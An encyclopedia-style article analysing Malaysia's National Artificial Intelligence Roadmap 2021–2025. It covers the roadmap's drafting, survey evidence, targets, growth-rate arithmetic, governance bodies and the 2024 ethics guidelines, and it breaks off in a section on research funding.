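# Malaysia's National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021–2025

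## How the roadmap was drafted and launched, 2020–2022

The National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021–2025 (AI-Rmap) was Malaysia's first full national plan for artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) issued it to create a self-sustaining "AI innovation ecosystem" by 2025, meaning a network of government bodies, universities, companies and citizens' groups that would develop and use AI. The roughly 90-page document sets out six strategies, on governance, research, digital infrastructure, talent, public awareness and the ecosystem itself. It also sets a target for extra economic growth and proposes 11 demonstration projects. The roadmap had no legal force, and several measures depended on other ministries, such as those for higher education and trade.

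### The policies around it

Malaysia already had many technology plans when MOSTI began work on the roadmap, and the drafters had to make it fit with at least five of them. Asia Society, an American non-profit that studies Asian affairs, wrote of the country's "boggling number of technology-related policies".

The broadest policy behind the roadmap was the Twelfth Malaysia Plan, the federal government's general development plan for 2021–2025, which supplied the timetable and general economic aims. The Economic Planning Unit in the Prime Minister's Department prepared the plan. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) said in a statement carried by Bernama, the national news agency, that the plan's measures on talent and technology adoption served the ministry's own science policy. The roadmap proposed that the government measure the economic effect of AI every year of the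 plan period.

The same planning unit was responsible for MyDIGITAL, the government's digital-economy programme. Its founding document, the Malaysia Digital Economy Blueprint, was published on 19 February 2021, while the roadmap was still being drafted. Later that year the unit added a National Fourth Industrial Revolution Policy, which covers technologies that join physical, digital and biological systems. The Economic Planning Unit's *Dasar 4IR Negara* (2021), the Malay text of that policy, lists AI as one of five foundation technologies, alongside the internet of things, blockchain, advanced materials, and cloud computing with big-data analytics. It sets a goal of raising productivity across all sectors by 30 per cent by 2030. It also places the policy and the Blueprint under a single national council with six thematic clusters. The science minister chaired the cluster on emerging technology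 and MOSTI ran its secretariat, but an office in the planning unit remained responsible for overall monitoring.

The other two policies came from MOSTI's side of government. The roadmap took its overall ambition from the National Policy on Science, Technology and Innovation 2021–2030, which aimed to turn Malaysia from a user of technology into a developer of it and a "high-tech nation" by 2030. The policy's action plan, MOSTI's *Pelan Tindakan* (2020), has steps for 2022, 2025 and 2030, including a top body under the prime minister to set the direction of science and innovation. Under the same policy, the Academy of Sciences Malaysia developed the 10-10 Malaysian Science, Technology, Innovation and Economy framework (10-10 MySTIE) (International Science Council, 2025). The framework matches ten fields of science and technology with ten areas of the economy and society, and MOSTI used it to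 pick 30 priority areas for research funding. It also influenced the roadmap, whose diagram of sectors that need AI uses the framework's ten areas, from energy to agriculture and forestry, and adds government.

The Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC), the government's digital agency, had earlier worked on a National AI Framework, which reportedly held 20 initiatives in six "building blocks". Asia Society described the roadmap as an extension of this framework, which MDEC had still not released, so outsiders cannot check how much of it the roadmap kept. MDEC stayed involved through a seat on the roadmap's technical committee.

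MOSTI had a plan for AI but did not control the main digital policy bodies, which answered to the Economic Planning Unit. The National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap therefore proposed another top-level body, an AI Coordination and Implementation Unit under the science minister.

### Who wrote it

MOSTI, through its National Science and Research Council, gave a grant of RM400,000 (about US$100,000 at the time) to Rose Alinda Alias, a professor of information systems at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia (UTM), a public university, to develop the roadmap. According to Alias and Puteh, in *UTM Experts Entrusted by MOSTI to Develop the National Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the project was initially planned to last three months from 1 December 2020, and Alias would lead four UTM experts and three outside consultants.

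Asia Society dates the drafting of the roadmap from December 2020 to March 2021, which matches the original schedule and ends with an online town hall on 15 March. But when Jamil (2021) reported in July that the team had finished the roadmap and presented it to MOSTI, she described six months of activity and 20 UTM experts from five faculties. *Town Hall Plan towards National Artificial Intelligence*, a note from AIBIG, an AI institute at Universiti Malaysia Kelantan, also describes MOSTI as still developing the roadmap at the time of the town hall. The team most likely had a full draft by then and kept revising it into the middle of the year.

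Because of Malaysia's pandemic lockdowns, the team did everything online. Besides the town hall, it ran a three-week national survey, one conference, four focus groups and ten "syndications", or rounds of detailed discussion, with industry. The team presented working online as an advantage and called the roadmap a "living document", which it would keep on a website and revise as comments came in.

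The published roadmap, MOSTI's *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025 (AI-RMAP)* (2021), lists 12 authors. Nine were from UTM, one was from a university in Saudi Arabia, and two were from industry: Dzaharudin Mansor, for the technology industry association PIKOM, and Amir Aznan Razelan of Seeloz, a Silicon Valley company with Malaysian roots that makes AI software for supply chains. The list of contributing organisations is longer and more international. It includes Microsoft, Huawei Malaysia, the AI company Skymind and the South African cryptocurrency firm Luno. It also includes Britain's Alan Turing Institute, the universities of Oxford and Southampton, and the British High Commission in Kuala Lumpur.

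Both industry authors worked in fields that the roadmap promotes. Dzaharudin Mansor was Microsoft Malaysia's national technology officer, as Alias and Puteh had announced at the start, though the published list gives only his role at PIKOM. Two passages of the roadmap recommend "hyper-scale" cloud computing, which Microsoft sells. Razelan was the chief executive of Seeloz, and the roadmap proposes that Malaysia become a world leader in AI-driven supply chains, with four of the 11 demonstration projects in that field. The drafters had an independent argument for this choice, since manufacturing, plantations, ports and trade make up much of Malaysia's economy. The two men may simply have written about what they knew best. Still, the team added no declaration of interests to its list of authors, and someone who read only the roadmap would not learn of the Microsoft connection.

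The drafters called their partnership of government, academia, industry and society the "quadruple helix". Society was represented mostly by technical communities, such as Women in AI and local user groups for the programming tools R and TensorFlow. The published lists contain no trade union, consumer association or human-rights group. This is relevant to Asia Society's warning that people outside the quadruple helix would have to scrutinise Malaysia's AI guidelines for bias.

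### The evidence it rested on

The team ran its survey in early 2021 to find out how far Malaysian organisations had got with AI. It received 173 valid responses: 66 from government bodies (38 per cent), 77 from companies (45 per cent), 24 from academic institutions (14 per cent) and 6 from others (3 per cent).

Organisations reported little progress on AI governance. 58.2 per cent had made no progress in establishing the right regulations and ethical frameworks for AI, and only 9.9 per cent reported full implementation. 47.5 per cent had no AI task force or committee, and 49.6 per cent had no risk-management and cybersecurity policy for AI. The most common precaution was securing AI systems, but 37.6 per cent had done nothing to secure them.

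Infrastructure looked somewhat better. Across all the questions on infrastructure and data, 31 per cent of answers were "none", 28 per cent "initial", 25 per cent "partial" and 16 per cent "full". Most organisations could store data, but far fewer could do much with it: 40.6 per cent had no predictive analytics, and 36.8 per cent had no policy or mechanism for sharing data with other organisations. MOSTI nevertheless concluded that high capacity in storage, bandwidth and computing indicated "a good readiness for AI". That reading is generous, since respondents rated their own capacity and only a small minority had put it to full use.

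Respondents to the questions on talent employed a total of 201 data scientists and wanted 432 by 2025. They also wanted to go from 94 data engineers to 263, and from 40 AI architects (people who design whole AI systems) to 171. Across all six job categories, they employed 668 staff in 2021 and wanted 1,669 by 2025, two and a half times as many. They ranked a shortage of candidates as the main obstacle to hiring, followed by a lack of budget.

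If MOSTI had drawn the 173 organisations in its survey at random, a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way. The margin would be about 11 points for the 77 companies alone and about 20 for the 24 academic institutions. The published percentages fit 141 respondents on governance and 133 on infrastructure, so roughly a fifth of the organisations seem to have skipped those questions.

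The bigger problem is that the respondents may not have been representative. MOSTI gives no response rate or sampling method in the roadmap, and organisations with an interest in AI were presumably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. If so, AI governance in Malaysia was worse than the figures suggest. The headcounts are totals for whoever replied, so they show that these employers wanted to hire, but not how many specialists Malaysia had or needed. The roadmap concedes that the survey had limitations and compares only the public and private sectors, because the other groups were too small. It found the public sector well behind on some aspects of governance and funding. For comparison, the Economic Planning Unit consulted 460 companies, 25 ministries and 51 agencies for its Fourth Industrial Revolution policy. The AI survey was good enough to show that many organisations were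 at an early stage, but too limited to serve as a baseline for measuring progress in 2025.

The drafters also relied on an older study, which the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) carried out for Microsoft in 2018. IDC questioned 100 business leaders and 100 workers in Malaysia as part of a comparison of 15 Asia-Pacific markets, and rated each market on strategy, investment, culture, capabilities, infrastructure and data. Malaysia scored below the regional average on all six, with the widest gaps in investment and data. Even so, 67 per cent of the leaders and 64 per cent of the workers expected AI to help them do their existing jobs better or to reduce repetitive tasks. Unlike the 2021 survey, the study compared Malaysia with other markets in the region. But it was just as small and was three years old by 2021, and Microsoft had an obvious interest in the remedy that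 the roadmap took from it, investment in cloud platforms.

### Three dates for one document

Sources disagree on the roadmap's date. Azmi (2021) wrote in *AI*, a July article for the news site Digital News Asia, that it had "launched" in March, probably referring to the town hall. The published text is dated 2021, but Adham Baba signed its foreword as science minister, and he was health minister until the government changed in August 2021. Malay Mail's *Mosti aims 5,000 employment opportunities next year, says minister* (2021) quoted him in the new post by 25 September. The foreword must therefore be later than UTM's announcement that the work was complete. In the acknowledgements, however, the drafters still thank his predecessor, Khairy Jamaluddin, as minister. MOSTI seems to have added a new foreword to a finished text without updating the acknowledgements.

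Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MOSTI National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025*, an entry in an online tracker of digital regulation, gives a more exact date, listing 1 December 2021 as the day MOSTI adopted the roadmap. MOSTI did not mention an earlier adoption when it launched the document, but the date is plausible. It matches the imprint, and less than two weeks later Astro Awani's *Capai 33 inisiatif ditetapkan, kenderaan elektrik antara fokus MOSTI tahun depan* (2021) reported Adham Baba's promise that the ministry would focus on the AI roadmap, among other things, in the first half of 2022.

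The public launch took place at a hotel in Kuala Lumpur on 9 August 2022, more than eight months after the tracker's adoption date and more than three months before the release of ChatGPT. Adham Baba presented the AI roadmap together with four others, on electrical and electronic technology, blockchain, advanced materials and robotics. Bernama's *MOSTI launches five Technology Roadmaps* (2022) gave the AI roadmap only one sentence, and Malay Mail only listed its title before discussing graphene.

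By then, 19 of the roadmap's 60 months had passed. The first of three phases in the published timetables covered 2021, so early tasks such as setting up exchanges on AI with other governments were due before the minister presented the plan to the public.

MOSTI never publicly explained the wait. The ministry's launch statement, *Strategi Pelan Hala Tuju Teknologi bagi Membangunkan Ekosistem, Inovasi dan Keupayaan Pengkomersialan* (2022), covers the aims of the five roadmaps but not their timing. An obvious possible cause is the change of government, which gave MOSTI a new minister weeks after UTM had delivered the roadmap. That could explain the delay up to December 2021, but it is unlikely to explain the eight months that followed.

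MOSTI appears to have finished several documents and held them for a joint launch, though this is an inference from the dates and no official has confirmed it. Its strategic plan for 2021–2025, which dates from Khairy Jamaluddin's time as minister, aimed to complete 11 roadmaps and guidelines in 2021 alone (MOSTI, 2021). The plan listed the four documents launched with the AI roadmap as work to be done. It did not list the AI roadmap, perhaps because UTM was already working on it. MyDIGITAL's *Publications*, a list on the digital programme's website, dates the AI, blockchain, advanced materials and robotics roadmaps to 2021.

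The roadmap was publicly known before its late launch. The drafters put material from the town hall online in March 2021. That July, Dzuleira Abu Bakar, the head of Technology Park Malaysia, told a conference that her organisation was "bound by the strongest obligation" to support the roadmap. The organisation, a MOSTI agency, was planning a 300-acre AI park.

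## What the roadmap promised

In the roadmap, MOSTI set out six strategies for building an AI ecosystem by 2025 and divided them into 22 numbered "strategic initiatives". Each initiative has a timetable in three phases, called horizons, with targets and lead agencies. The table gives the firmest targets under each strategy.

| Strategy | Initiatives | Main targets | Lead agencies | Sums stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
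| 1. Governance | 5 | All ministries and agencies adopt cybersecurity policies for AI and share data; an AI code of ethics | MOSTI; MAMPU (the government's administrative modernisation unit); MDEC | None |
| 2. Research and development | 5 | 10 AI centres of excellence; 20 postgraduate scholarships; 20 post-doctoral fellowships | MOSTI; ministries of higher education and trade | RM10 million, then RM15 million |
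| 3. Digital infrastructure | 3 | 875,000 small firms use the cloud for AI; all households have internet access | Small-business and investment agencies; communications regulator | None |
| 4. Talent | 3 | 200,000 school pupils learn about AI; 500,000 employees register for retraining | Ministries of education and human resources; Malaysia Productivity Corporation | None |
| 5. Awareness and adoption | 2 | 8,000 people attend awareness programmes; 5,000 small firms learn about an AI rating | MOSTI; MDEC; small-business agency | None |
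| 6. Innovation ecosystem | 4 | 11 consortia within the first year; 11 demonstration projects | MOSTI | RM60.4 million |

### Two new bodies

The roadmap described the lack of a central structure as Malaysia's main problem in AI policy. Agencies planned their AI projects separately, which the roadmap said wasted money and staff. It proposed an AI Coordination and Implementation Unit (AI-CIU) as the "apex government body on all matters related to AI". The unit would arbitrate on AI issues across the country and answer directly to the science minister. Its first task would be to set up a Foresight Committee of officials and outside experts, who would watch for new technologies and advise on policy. On their recommendation, the unit would then create temporary committees on subjects such as research and AI law.

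The roadmap named six conditions for its success, one of which was an "empowered" unit that could outlast changes of leadership and government. The concern was justified, since both the government and the science minister changed before the roadmap was launched. But the roadmap did little to make the unit durable. The unit would have depended on one minister, who had no authority over the other ministries, and the roadmap specified neither legal powers nor staff for it. Initiative 1.1 is named after the unit, but its timetable has no target, date or budget for creating it. The timetable instead lists a review of existing laws, an AI investment policy and a plan to turn Technology Park Malaysia into a National AI Park. In practice, MOSTI coordinated the roadmap through a National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee, according to the International Science Council.

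The second body was the AI-Catalyst, an innovation hub that the roadmap compared to an "AI factory". It would host consortia online rather than in a building of its own. Each consortium would be an industry-led group of companies, universities, public agencies and community organisations working on one national problem. The reasoning was that Malaysia had few AI specialists and that useful data was held by separate organisations, so partners would achieve more by pooling staff, money and data under agreed rules. MOSTI planned to set up the hub's administration and all 11 consortia in 2021. Technology providers would form a network to share resources in 2022–2023, and the hub would fund itself by 2025.

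The order of these steps was a problem. The hub depended on the AI-CIU "or similar task force" to decide how to form the consortia, but the roadmap set a deadline only for the hub. The partners also needed legal agreements before they could share data. MOSTI scheduled the templates for 2023–2024, although it expected the first projects to start delivering in 2022–2023.

### Principles, a code of ethics and a risk system

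MOSTI adopted seven principles of "responsible AI". Four of them are fairness, accountability, transparency and inclusiveness. The others are that AI systems should be reliable, safe and controllable, that they should protect people's privacy and be secure, and that they should make human lives better and happier.

The roadmap briefly explains each principle. Under fairness, for example, an AI system that advises on loans should make the same recommendation to everyone in similar financial circumstances. Under accountability, organisations could copy the internal review boards used in healthcare.

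These explanations are clear enough as statements of intent, but they don't address the hard cases. Fairness depends largely on which applicants count as "similar", a sensitive question in Malaysia, where affirmative action for the majority population dates back to 1970. Asia Society asked whether AI systems trained on Malaysian data could avoid worsening existing ethnic bias, and the fairness principle doesn't show developers how to do this. The privacy principle requires AI systems to comply with "applicable privacy laws", but Asia Society pointed out that Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act did not cover the government. The principle therefore applied least to the ministries, and MOSTI wanted all of them to share data with one another.

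A code of ethics was supposed to turn the principles into practice. In the draft that the team presented in March 2021, the first phase included a benchmarking study of foreign codes, a first version of Malaysia's own code, a set of ethical standards and a Centre for Data Ethics. A national discussion and the final code would follow in 2023–2024. The published version drops the centre and lists only a benchmarking study, two international conferences and the code itself as targets. MOSTI made the digital agency MDEC responsible for the code and expected the AI-CIU to apply it within the ecosystem. In the end, the ministry published its own guidelines in September 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia issues National Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2024).

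The roadmap also promised an AI risk management system. MOSTI would develop it in 2021–2022, promote it in 2023–2024 and then build it into partnerships between government and business. Half of the organisations in the 2021 survey had no risk policy for AI, so the need was clear. But the roadmap did not specify which risks the system would cover, who would have to use it or what would happen to a project that failed an assessment.

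### Research, infrastructure and people

For research, MOSTI proposed to ring-fence RM10 million for AI work in five priority areas, followed by RM15 million for all other areas, a total of about US$6 million at the time. It also proposed ten centres of excellence in existing research institutes, 20 AI projects in those institutes' own fields, and 100 projects that used AI outside science and technology. A "policy sandbox" would let researchers use large commercial cloud services and shared data under special rules. An outsider could check most of these modest aims. They are very small beside the national goal that the roadmap cites in support, to raise research spending from 1.08 per cent of GDP to 3.5 per cent by 2030.

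The cloud target was far more ambitious. MOSTI wanted 80 per cent of organisations, or 875,000 micro, small and medium-sized firms, to adopt cloud computing and storage for AI. MyDIGITAL, the government's digital-economy programme, also had a 2025 target of 875,000, but for small firms using e-commerce. It reported that 725,285 firms, or 83 per cent of the target, were already doing so by 2021. Running AI in the cloud is a much bigger step than selling online, and many organisations in the roadmap survey had no predictive analytics. MOSTI set its target before it knew how many firms used the cloud for AI, and its first planned activity was a study to find out.

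The talent strategy has the largest headcount targets. Besides the 200,000 pupils, MOSTI wanted 87,500 educators competent in AI, 1,000 graduates with industry experience and 20 working professionals with AI doctorates. A visa would attract 100 "AI champions", with priority for leading Malaysian experts at home and abroad. Childcare and remote work would help bring back 10,000 people with AI skills who had retired or left their jobs, many of them women. The roadmap gives no estimate of how many such people existed.

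Retraining would take place mainly on a new online platform, starting with workers in the sectors most exposed to AI. MOSTI aimed to register 500,000 employees but expected only 5,000 of them, or 1%, to be active in any month, so registrations would have been a poor measure of the platform's effect. The targets of 50,000 retrained workers and 133,000 retrained technicians and skilled labourers are more meaningful, though MOSTI did not define "retrained" or plan to check whether people used their new skills.

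To raise public awareness, MOSTI planned 260 podcasts, 260 YouTube videos and 260 Twitter posts, or one of each per week for five years. It also planned 100 radio talk shows and 40 television programmes. One purpose was to reduce "AI fear", but none of the targets measured whether the public became less afraid or better informed. To encourage adoption, the ministry proposed an "AI SCORE" rating and wanted 50 universities, 15 government bodies and 15 state-linked companies to earn five stars. The roadmap does not explain how an organisation would earn a star.

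### Eleven projects and a bet on supply chains

The 11 national AI use cases were demonstration projects in five areas:

- **Agriculture and forestry:** a supply-chain management system for palm oil, and robotic harvesting with autonomous vehicles, drones and exoskeletons.
- **Education:** personalised learning, automated marking, and a system to match graduates with jobs.
- **Healthcare:** COVID-19 vaccine distribution, preventive care for heart disease, image analysis to prevent blindness, and 3D-printed moulds for use before cleft surgery.
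- **Transport:** AI-driven maintenance of public transport.
- **Public services:** automation of routine government work.

MOSTI set aside RM50 million for ten of the projects, an average of RM5 million (about US$1.25 million) each. MAMPU would pay for the eleventh, a public services project. Half of the funding was to come from MOSTI's Malaysia Grand Challenge fund and half from grants that matched industry contributions, so the ministry still had to secure much of it. RM5 million could pay for a prototype but seems very little for a working national system in public transport or plantation robotics.

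Only the vaccine project had numerical goals for its results: a 20 per cent cut in spending on supplies and a 40 per cent cut in logistics costs. For most of the others, MOSTI's target was "implementation and delivery", which a team could meet even if nobody used its software.

The roadmap aims for Malaysia to lead the world in AI for supply chains, because trade and manufacturing are important to the economy. It also argues that other countries had publicly concentrated on fields such as defence, cybersecurity, energy and healthcare, which left an opening. This was a sensible way for a middle-sized country to choose a speciality, but the roadmap only half commits to its choice. It counts four of its 11 projects as addressing supply chains, and only the palm-oil and vaccine systems obviously fit that description. Healthcare and education had seven projects between them. MOSTI scheduled a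 regional centre of excellence for AI in supply chains for the last phase, 2024–2025, too late for it to contribute much to the projects.

Amir Aznan Razelan, the Seeloz executive among the roadmap's authors, was a co-founder of the company and its chief operating officer in August 2022, according to Business Today's *Empower Malaysia industry academia partnership to upskill 30000 on supply chain automation* (2022). Seeloz's *Supply Chain Automation Suite User Guide* (2021) lists the product's two core modules as "Autonomous Procurement & Inventory" (AP&I) and "Control Tower". The roadmap's palm-oil project relies on an "Autonomous Procurement & Inventory Management System", and the diagram for its vaccine project includes both AP&I and a control tower.

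Asia Society raised a different concern about the workers in these supply chains. The harvesting project was meant to keep plantations productive despite a labour shortage, in an industry that faced allegations of forced labour. Machines could take over some of the worst work, but they could also give plantation companies more control over low-paid workers. Asia Society argued that any code of ethics would have to take this into account. MOSTI's description of the project covers productivity and revenue, but the only safeguard it includes for workers is an exoskeleton to lighten their loads.

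### The growth target

MOSTI's target for the whole economy was a 30 per cent increase in the growth rate of GDP, not in GDP itself. The figure came from a 2018 simulation with data from the consulting firm McKinsey, in which Malaysia's economy would grow by 4.4 per cent a year without AI and 5.6 per cent with it. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is about 27 per cent of 4.4, which the roadmap rounded up to 30.

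The effect on the size of the economy is much smaller. If GDP grew by 5.6 per cent a year with AI and 4.4 per cent without it, it would be about 6 per cent higher with AI after five years (1.056^5 / 1.044^5 ≈ 1.059). At the same rates, the gap would take about 23 years to reach 30 per cent.

Even 6 per cent by 2025 was optimistic. The calculation assumes that AI adds the full 1.2 points from the first year, before firms have had time to adopt it, whereas the simulation used growth forecasts for 2017–2030. The roadmap also acknowledges that growth had fallen below 4 per cent during the pandemic. Because the target was a percentage of growth, slower growth made it easier to meet. If the economy would have grown by 2 per cent without AI, an extra 0.6 points would have been enough.

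Officials later dropped the word "growth". Media Selangor's *Malaysia's AI Roadmap 2021-2025 achieves 63 pct completion milestone by third quarter* (2024) reports that the deputy science minister, Mohammad Yusof Apdal, said in October 2024 that AI should produce a 30 per cent increase in "gross domestic product estimates". Taken literally, that increase is about five times what the original numbers imply for 2025.

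Progress towards the target would have been hard to measure under either reading. GDP statistics show how fast the economy grew, but not how fast it would have grown without AI. The roadmap proposed an annual assessment that could have produced an estimate, but gave it no method, budget or responsible agency.

### The roadmap as a plan

Most targets count activities, such as workshops held, people attending and memorandums signed. MOSTI could meet many of these and still change little. Fewer measure results, such as people returning to work, firms adopting the cloud, or a place in the top 40 of an international index of open government data. Several "targets" are only headings with no figure, such as "number of incentives" or "number of standards developed", so there was no way to judge whether MOSTI had met them.

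MOSTI published budget figures only for the ring-fenced research funds and strategy six, which together come to RM85.4 million, or about US$21 million. Strategy six allocated RM50 million to the 11 projects, RM3.5 million to international cooperation, and the remaining RM6.9 million to the AI-Catalyst, a national alliance of AI organisations, a directory of experts and the supply-chain centre. The text refers to tables that show a proposed budget for some of these measures, but the published tables have no budget column. The drafters probably costed the plan in more detail than MOSTI published.

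Four strategies have no stated budget, including the one for talent. If MOSTI had spent all of strategy six's RM60.4 million on retraining the 183,000 workers, technicians and skilled labourers, it would have had RM330 (about US$80) for each. Other ministries and training funds would have had to pay for most of the programme, and the roadmap contains no commitment from them. The roadmap lists "adequate funding" among its conditions for success, which suggests that its drafters knew it was not yet in place.

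The document is also inconsistent in places. The text on awareness promises training for 3,600 officials and 600 researchers, while the table lists 8,000 attendees and 640 researchers. The fifth initiative in the research strategy is about data sharing in government in the overview, but about research funding on the detailed pages. The graduate-matching project has the same stated objective as the personalised learning system, apparently because of a copying error. The budget refers to 10 use cases and most other passages to 11, because MAMPU was paying for one of them.

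The differing dates for the three horizons matter more, because a "Horizon 1" task completed in late 2022 could be on time under one strategy and a year late under another. *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap (AI‑Rmap)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, dates the horizons 2021–2022, 2023–2024 and 2025, and lists them among the means of monitoring progress. MOSTI used those dates for governance, research and talent, with the last horizon running from 2025 "onwards". For infrastructure and the innovation ecosystem, it used 2021, 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. For the initiative on AI adoption, 2022 belonged to both of the first two horizons.

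## How far it was carried out under the science ministry, 2022–2024

### Who ran the roadmap

The AI-CIU, planned as the top government body on AI, seems never to have been set up. Bernama's *Malaysia's AI Roadmap 2021-2025 Achieves 63 Pct Completion Milestone* (2024) reports that the deputy science minister, Mohammad Yusof Apdal, told parliament on 17 October 2024 that the National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee (NBAIC) oversaw the work. This committee had a broader brief than the one planned for the AI-CIU.

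In April 2026, Malaysia's national contact point added an entry on the roadmap, *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap (AI‑Rmap)*, to the OECD's database. The entry lists the AI-CIU as the monitoring body, but earlier describes the unit as "proposed". The other monitoring methods it lists, such as horizon scanning and annual economic assessments, also come from the roadmap. Whoever filled in the entry probably copied the plan without checking what had happened to it. There is no public record of the AI-CIU having a head, staff or meetings, or of the Foresight Committee it was meant to set up.

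It is unclear exactly when the NBAIC was formed. MOSTI did not mention an oversight body when it launched the roadmap in August 2022. Nurfadhlina Mohd Sharef, a computer scientist at Universiti Putra Malaysia, wrote in *Enabling the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025) that the ministry set up the committee to coordinate and monitor the roadmap's action plans. Mohd Sharef cites a Ministry of Communications news item of 4 December 2022, so the committee probably existed within four months of the launch. MOSTI does not appear to have published a list of its members. The NBAIC had a working committee, which the deputy prime minister later thanked for its part in the ethics guidelines. As its name implies, the NBAIC also dealt with blockchain.

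There is no trace of the AI-Catalyst hub either. The nearest thing to a consortium is the Malaysia AI Consortium (MAIC). Warta Oriental (2024), a Malay-language news site, shows Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim handing its letter of appointment to the vice-chancellor of Universiti Teknologi Malaysia (UTM) at a conference in Kuala Lumpur, with the science minister, Chang Lih Kang, beside them. In a second case study, *Advancing with AI at the fore*, Mohd Sharef credits the consortium with promoting research, commercialisation, talent and governance frameworks. That is a general mandate for one national body under a university, whereas the roadmap called for 11 industry-led groups, each working on one problem.

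Meanwhile, the government's digital-economy programme had its own AI measures. A different body, the national council on the digital economy and the Fourth Industrial Revolution, monitored that programme's blueprint, according to the Digital Ministry as quoted in Bernama's *RTEDM Outlines Initiatives To Promote Adoption Of Emerging Technologies, Including AI* (2025). More than two years after the roadmap's launch, agencies were still planning AI separately, a problem the roadmap had identified.

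### The official figure of 63 per cent

In the same parliamentary answer, the deputy minister said that implementation of the roadmap had reached 63 per cent by the third quarter of 2024, across "more than 24 action plans". This is the only widely known official measure of overall progress, and it is very hard to interpret.

The number of plans does not match the roadmap, which has 22 strategic initiatives and many more individual targets. MOSTI must have regrouped them, but it has not published the new list. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. It could be the share of plans finished (17 out of 27, for example, is 63 per cent), or it could equally be an average in which a half-finished plan counts as 50 per cent. If every plan had the same weight, a series of podcasts would have counted as much as retraining 133,000 technicians and labourers.

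MOSTI's *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics* describes "two action plans" under the roadmap, one of which is the development of the guidelines themselves. An action plan like this could be complete on the day MOSTI published a document, whether or not anyone followed it. The ministry launched the guidelines on 20 September 2024, ten days before the end of the quarter that the deputy minister reported on.

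By the end of September 2024, 45 of the 60 months from January 2021 to December 2025 had passed, or 75 per cent, so progress of 63 per cent put the roadmap 12 points behind schedule. Counted from the launch on 9 August 2022, however, 783 of 1,240 days had passed, or 63 per cent, which put MOSTI exactly on schedule. The match is probably a coincidence, and both comparisons assume that the work was spread evenly, whereas ministries tend to finish the easy tasks first. MOSTI seems to have expected some of the work to run late. Bernama (2024) reported in March that Chang was planning to continue the ministry's technology roadmaps until 2030, so that existing initiatives could "achieve the set targets".

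When the deputy minister misstated the growth target as a 30 per cent rise in GDP itself, he may have been repeating the question. The order paper for that day, Dewan Rakyat's *Aturan Urusan Mesyuarat* (2024), shows that the member for Kubang Pasu, Ku Abd Rahman Ku Ismail, had described the target in the same way. He also asked what the government was doing about Malaysia's lag in high-performance computing, but Bernama reported no reply to that part. The deputy minister conceded that it was "challenging" to isolate AI's contribution because so many industries use it. That is true, but the roadmap had proposed an annual assessment for this purpose. If MOSTI had carried one out, he would presumably have quoted it.

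He instead cited the Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, in which Malaysia rose from 29th in 2022 to 23rd in 2023. He said the rise reflected "the gradual implementation of AI-related initiatives". The roadmap gave Malaysia's 2020 rank as 28th, so the country had slipped one place by 2022, the year of the launch. Its gain was six places from 2022 but five from 2020.

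A rank can show roughly where a government stands among others, but it also changes when other countries improve or fall back, and it reflects everything that affects readiness, including policies unrelated to MOSTI. A rise of six places in the first full year after the launch is consistent with a successful roadmap, but the Digital Ministry's work or private investment could also explain most of it. The index also doesn't measure progress towards the roadmap's targets, so Malaysia could rise in it without starting any of the 11 demonstration projects.

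### The ethics guidelines

The clearest product of the roadmap is the National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE). In March 2024 Chang promised them for the second quarter of the year, but on 3 July the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that MOSTI was still researching and developing them, according to Scoop's *AI guidelines will be set to ensure safe use, development* (2024). The deputy prime minister, Fadillah Yusof, launched them in Putrajaya on 20 September. MOSTI produced the guidelines itself rather than leaving them to MDEC, and had help from the NBAIC's working committee and UTM.

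The roadmap's influence on the guidelines is unusually clear. The first of their five stated objectives is to support the roadmap, and they repeat its seven principles unchanged. The other objectives are to put those principles into practice, build trust, manage the risks of AI and increase its economic benefits.

The guidelines address three groups, each with its own part:

- **End users**, meaning the general public, learn about their rights and responsibilities and what they can and cannot do with AI.
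- **Policymakers** get advice on balancing innovation against accountability, fairness and risk. MOSTI (2024) said in its launch statement that this part was also meant for organisations outside government that set policy for their supply chains.
- **Developers, designers, technology providers and suppliers** get responsible practices for their industry and examples from different sectors.

The code of ethics that the roadmap promised is in the part for developers. According to the table of contents, it takes up one page of a document with more than 130.

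The guidelines describe themselves as voluntary, and the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2024) confirmed that they were "not legally binding at this juncture". In his foreword, Fadillah went further than the guidelines, writing that policymakers must pass laws to protect consumers and give them the right to an explanation, to have personal data deleted and to collective redress. Because the guidelines are voluntary, they can only recommend such rights. Responsibility for legislation was also moving away from MOSTI. Bernama's *Dewan Rakyat News-In-Brief* (2024) reports that on 16 October the Digital Ministry was still examining whether Malaysia needed an AI bill, with the European Union's AI Act as its guide.

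In The Star's *Expert* (2024), Azree Nazri, a researcher at Universiti Putra Malaysia, welcomed the guidelines but said that a code of ethics should cover private companies as well as government bodies. The guidelines already covered both, with one part for developers and suppliers, but included no means of making companies comply. The government set stricter rules for itself. The *Guidelines for the Adoption of AI in the Public Sector*, from the Digital Ministry's National Digital Department (JDN), "mandate compliance" with seven principles of their own.

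The guidelines also lagged behind the technology. They explain generative AI and mention ChatGPT, which had been public for 22 months by then, but leave policy on generative AI, including questions of intellectual property, to "the next version". MOSTI called the guidelines a living document and invited each industry to write its own, arguing that monitoring works best when it fits the sector. That argument is reasonable, but the detailed rules then depended on bodies with no obligation to write any.

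Work on technical standards also made some progress. The Department of Standards Malaysia, an agency of the trade ministry, formed an AI technical committee with members from several sectors in 2023, according to Mohd Sharef. MOSTI and the trade ministry also took part in international work on the ISO/IEC 42000 series of AI standards. In his preface to the guidelines, Chang counted standards development as part of the roadmap's governance strategy. The roadmap set no figure for standards, so almost any activity would have met its target.

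### Research money and a new faculty

Universities received more money for AI than the RM25 million the roadmap had proposed, but it came from a different source. The 2024 federal budget allocated RM20 million to UTM for the country's first AI faculty, and the 2025 budget raised AI funding for research universities to RM50 million.

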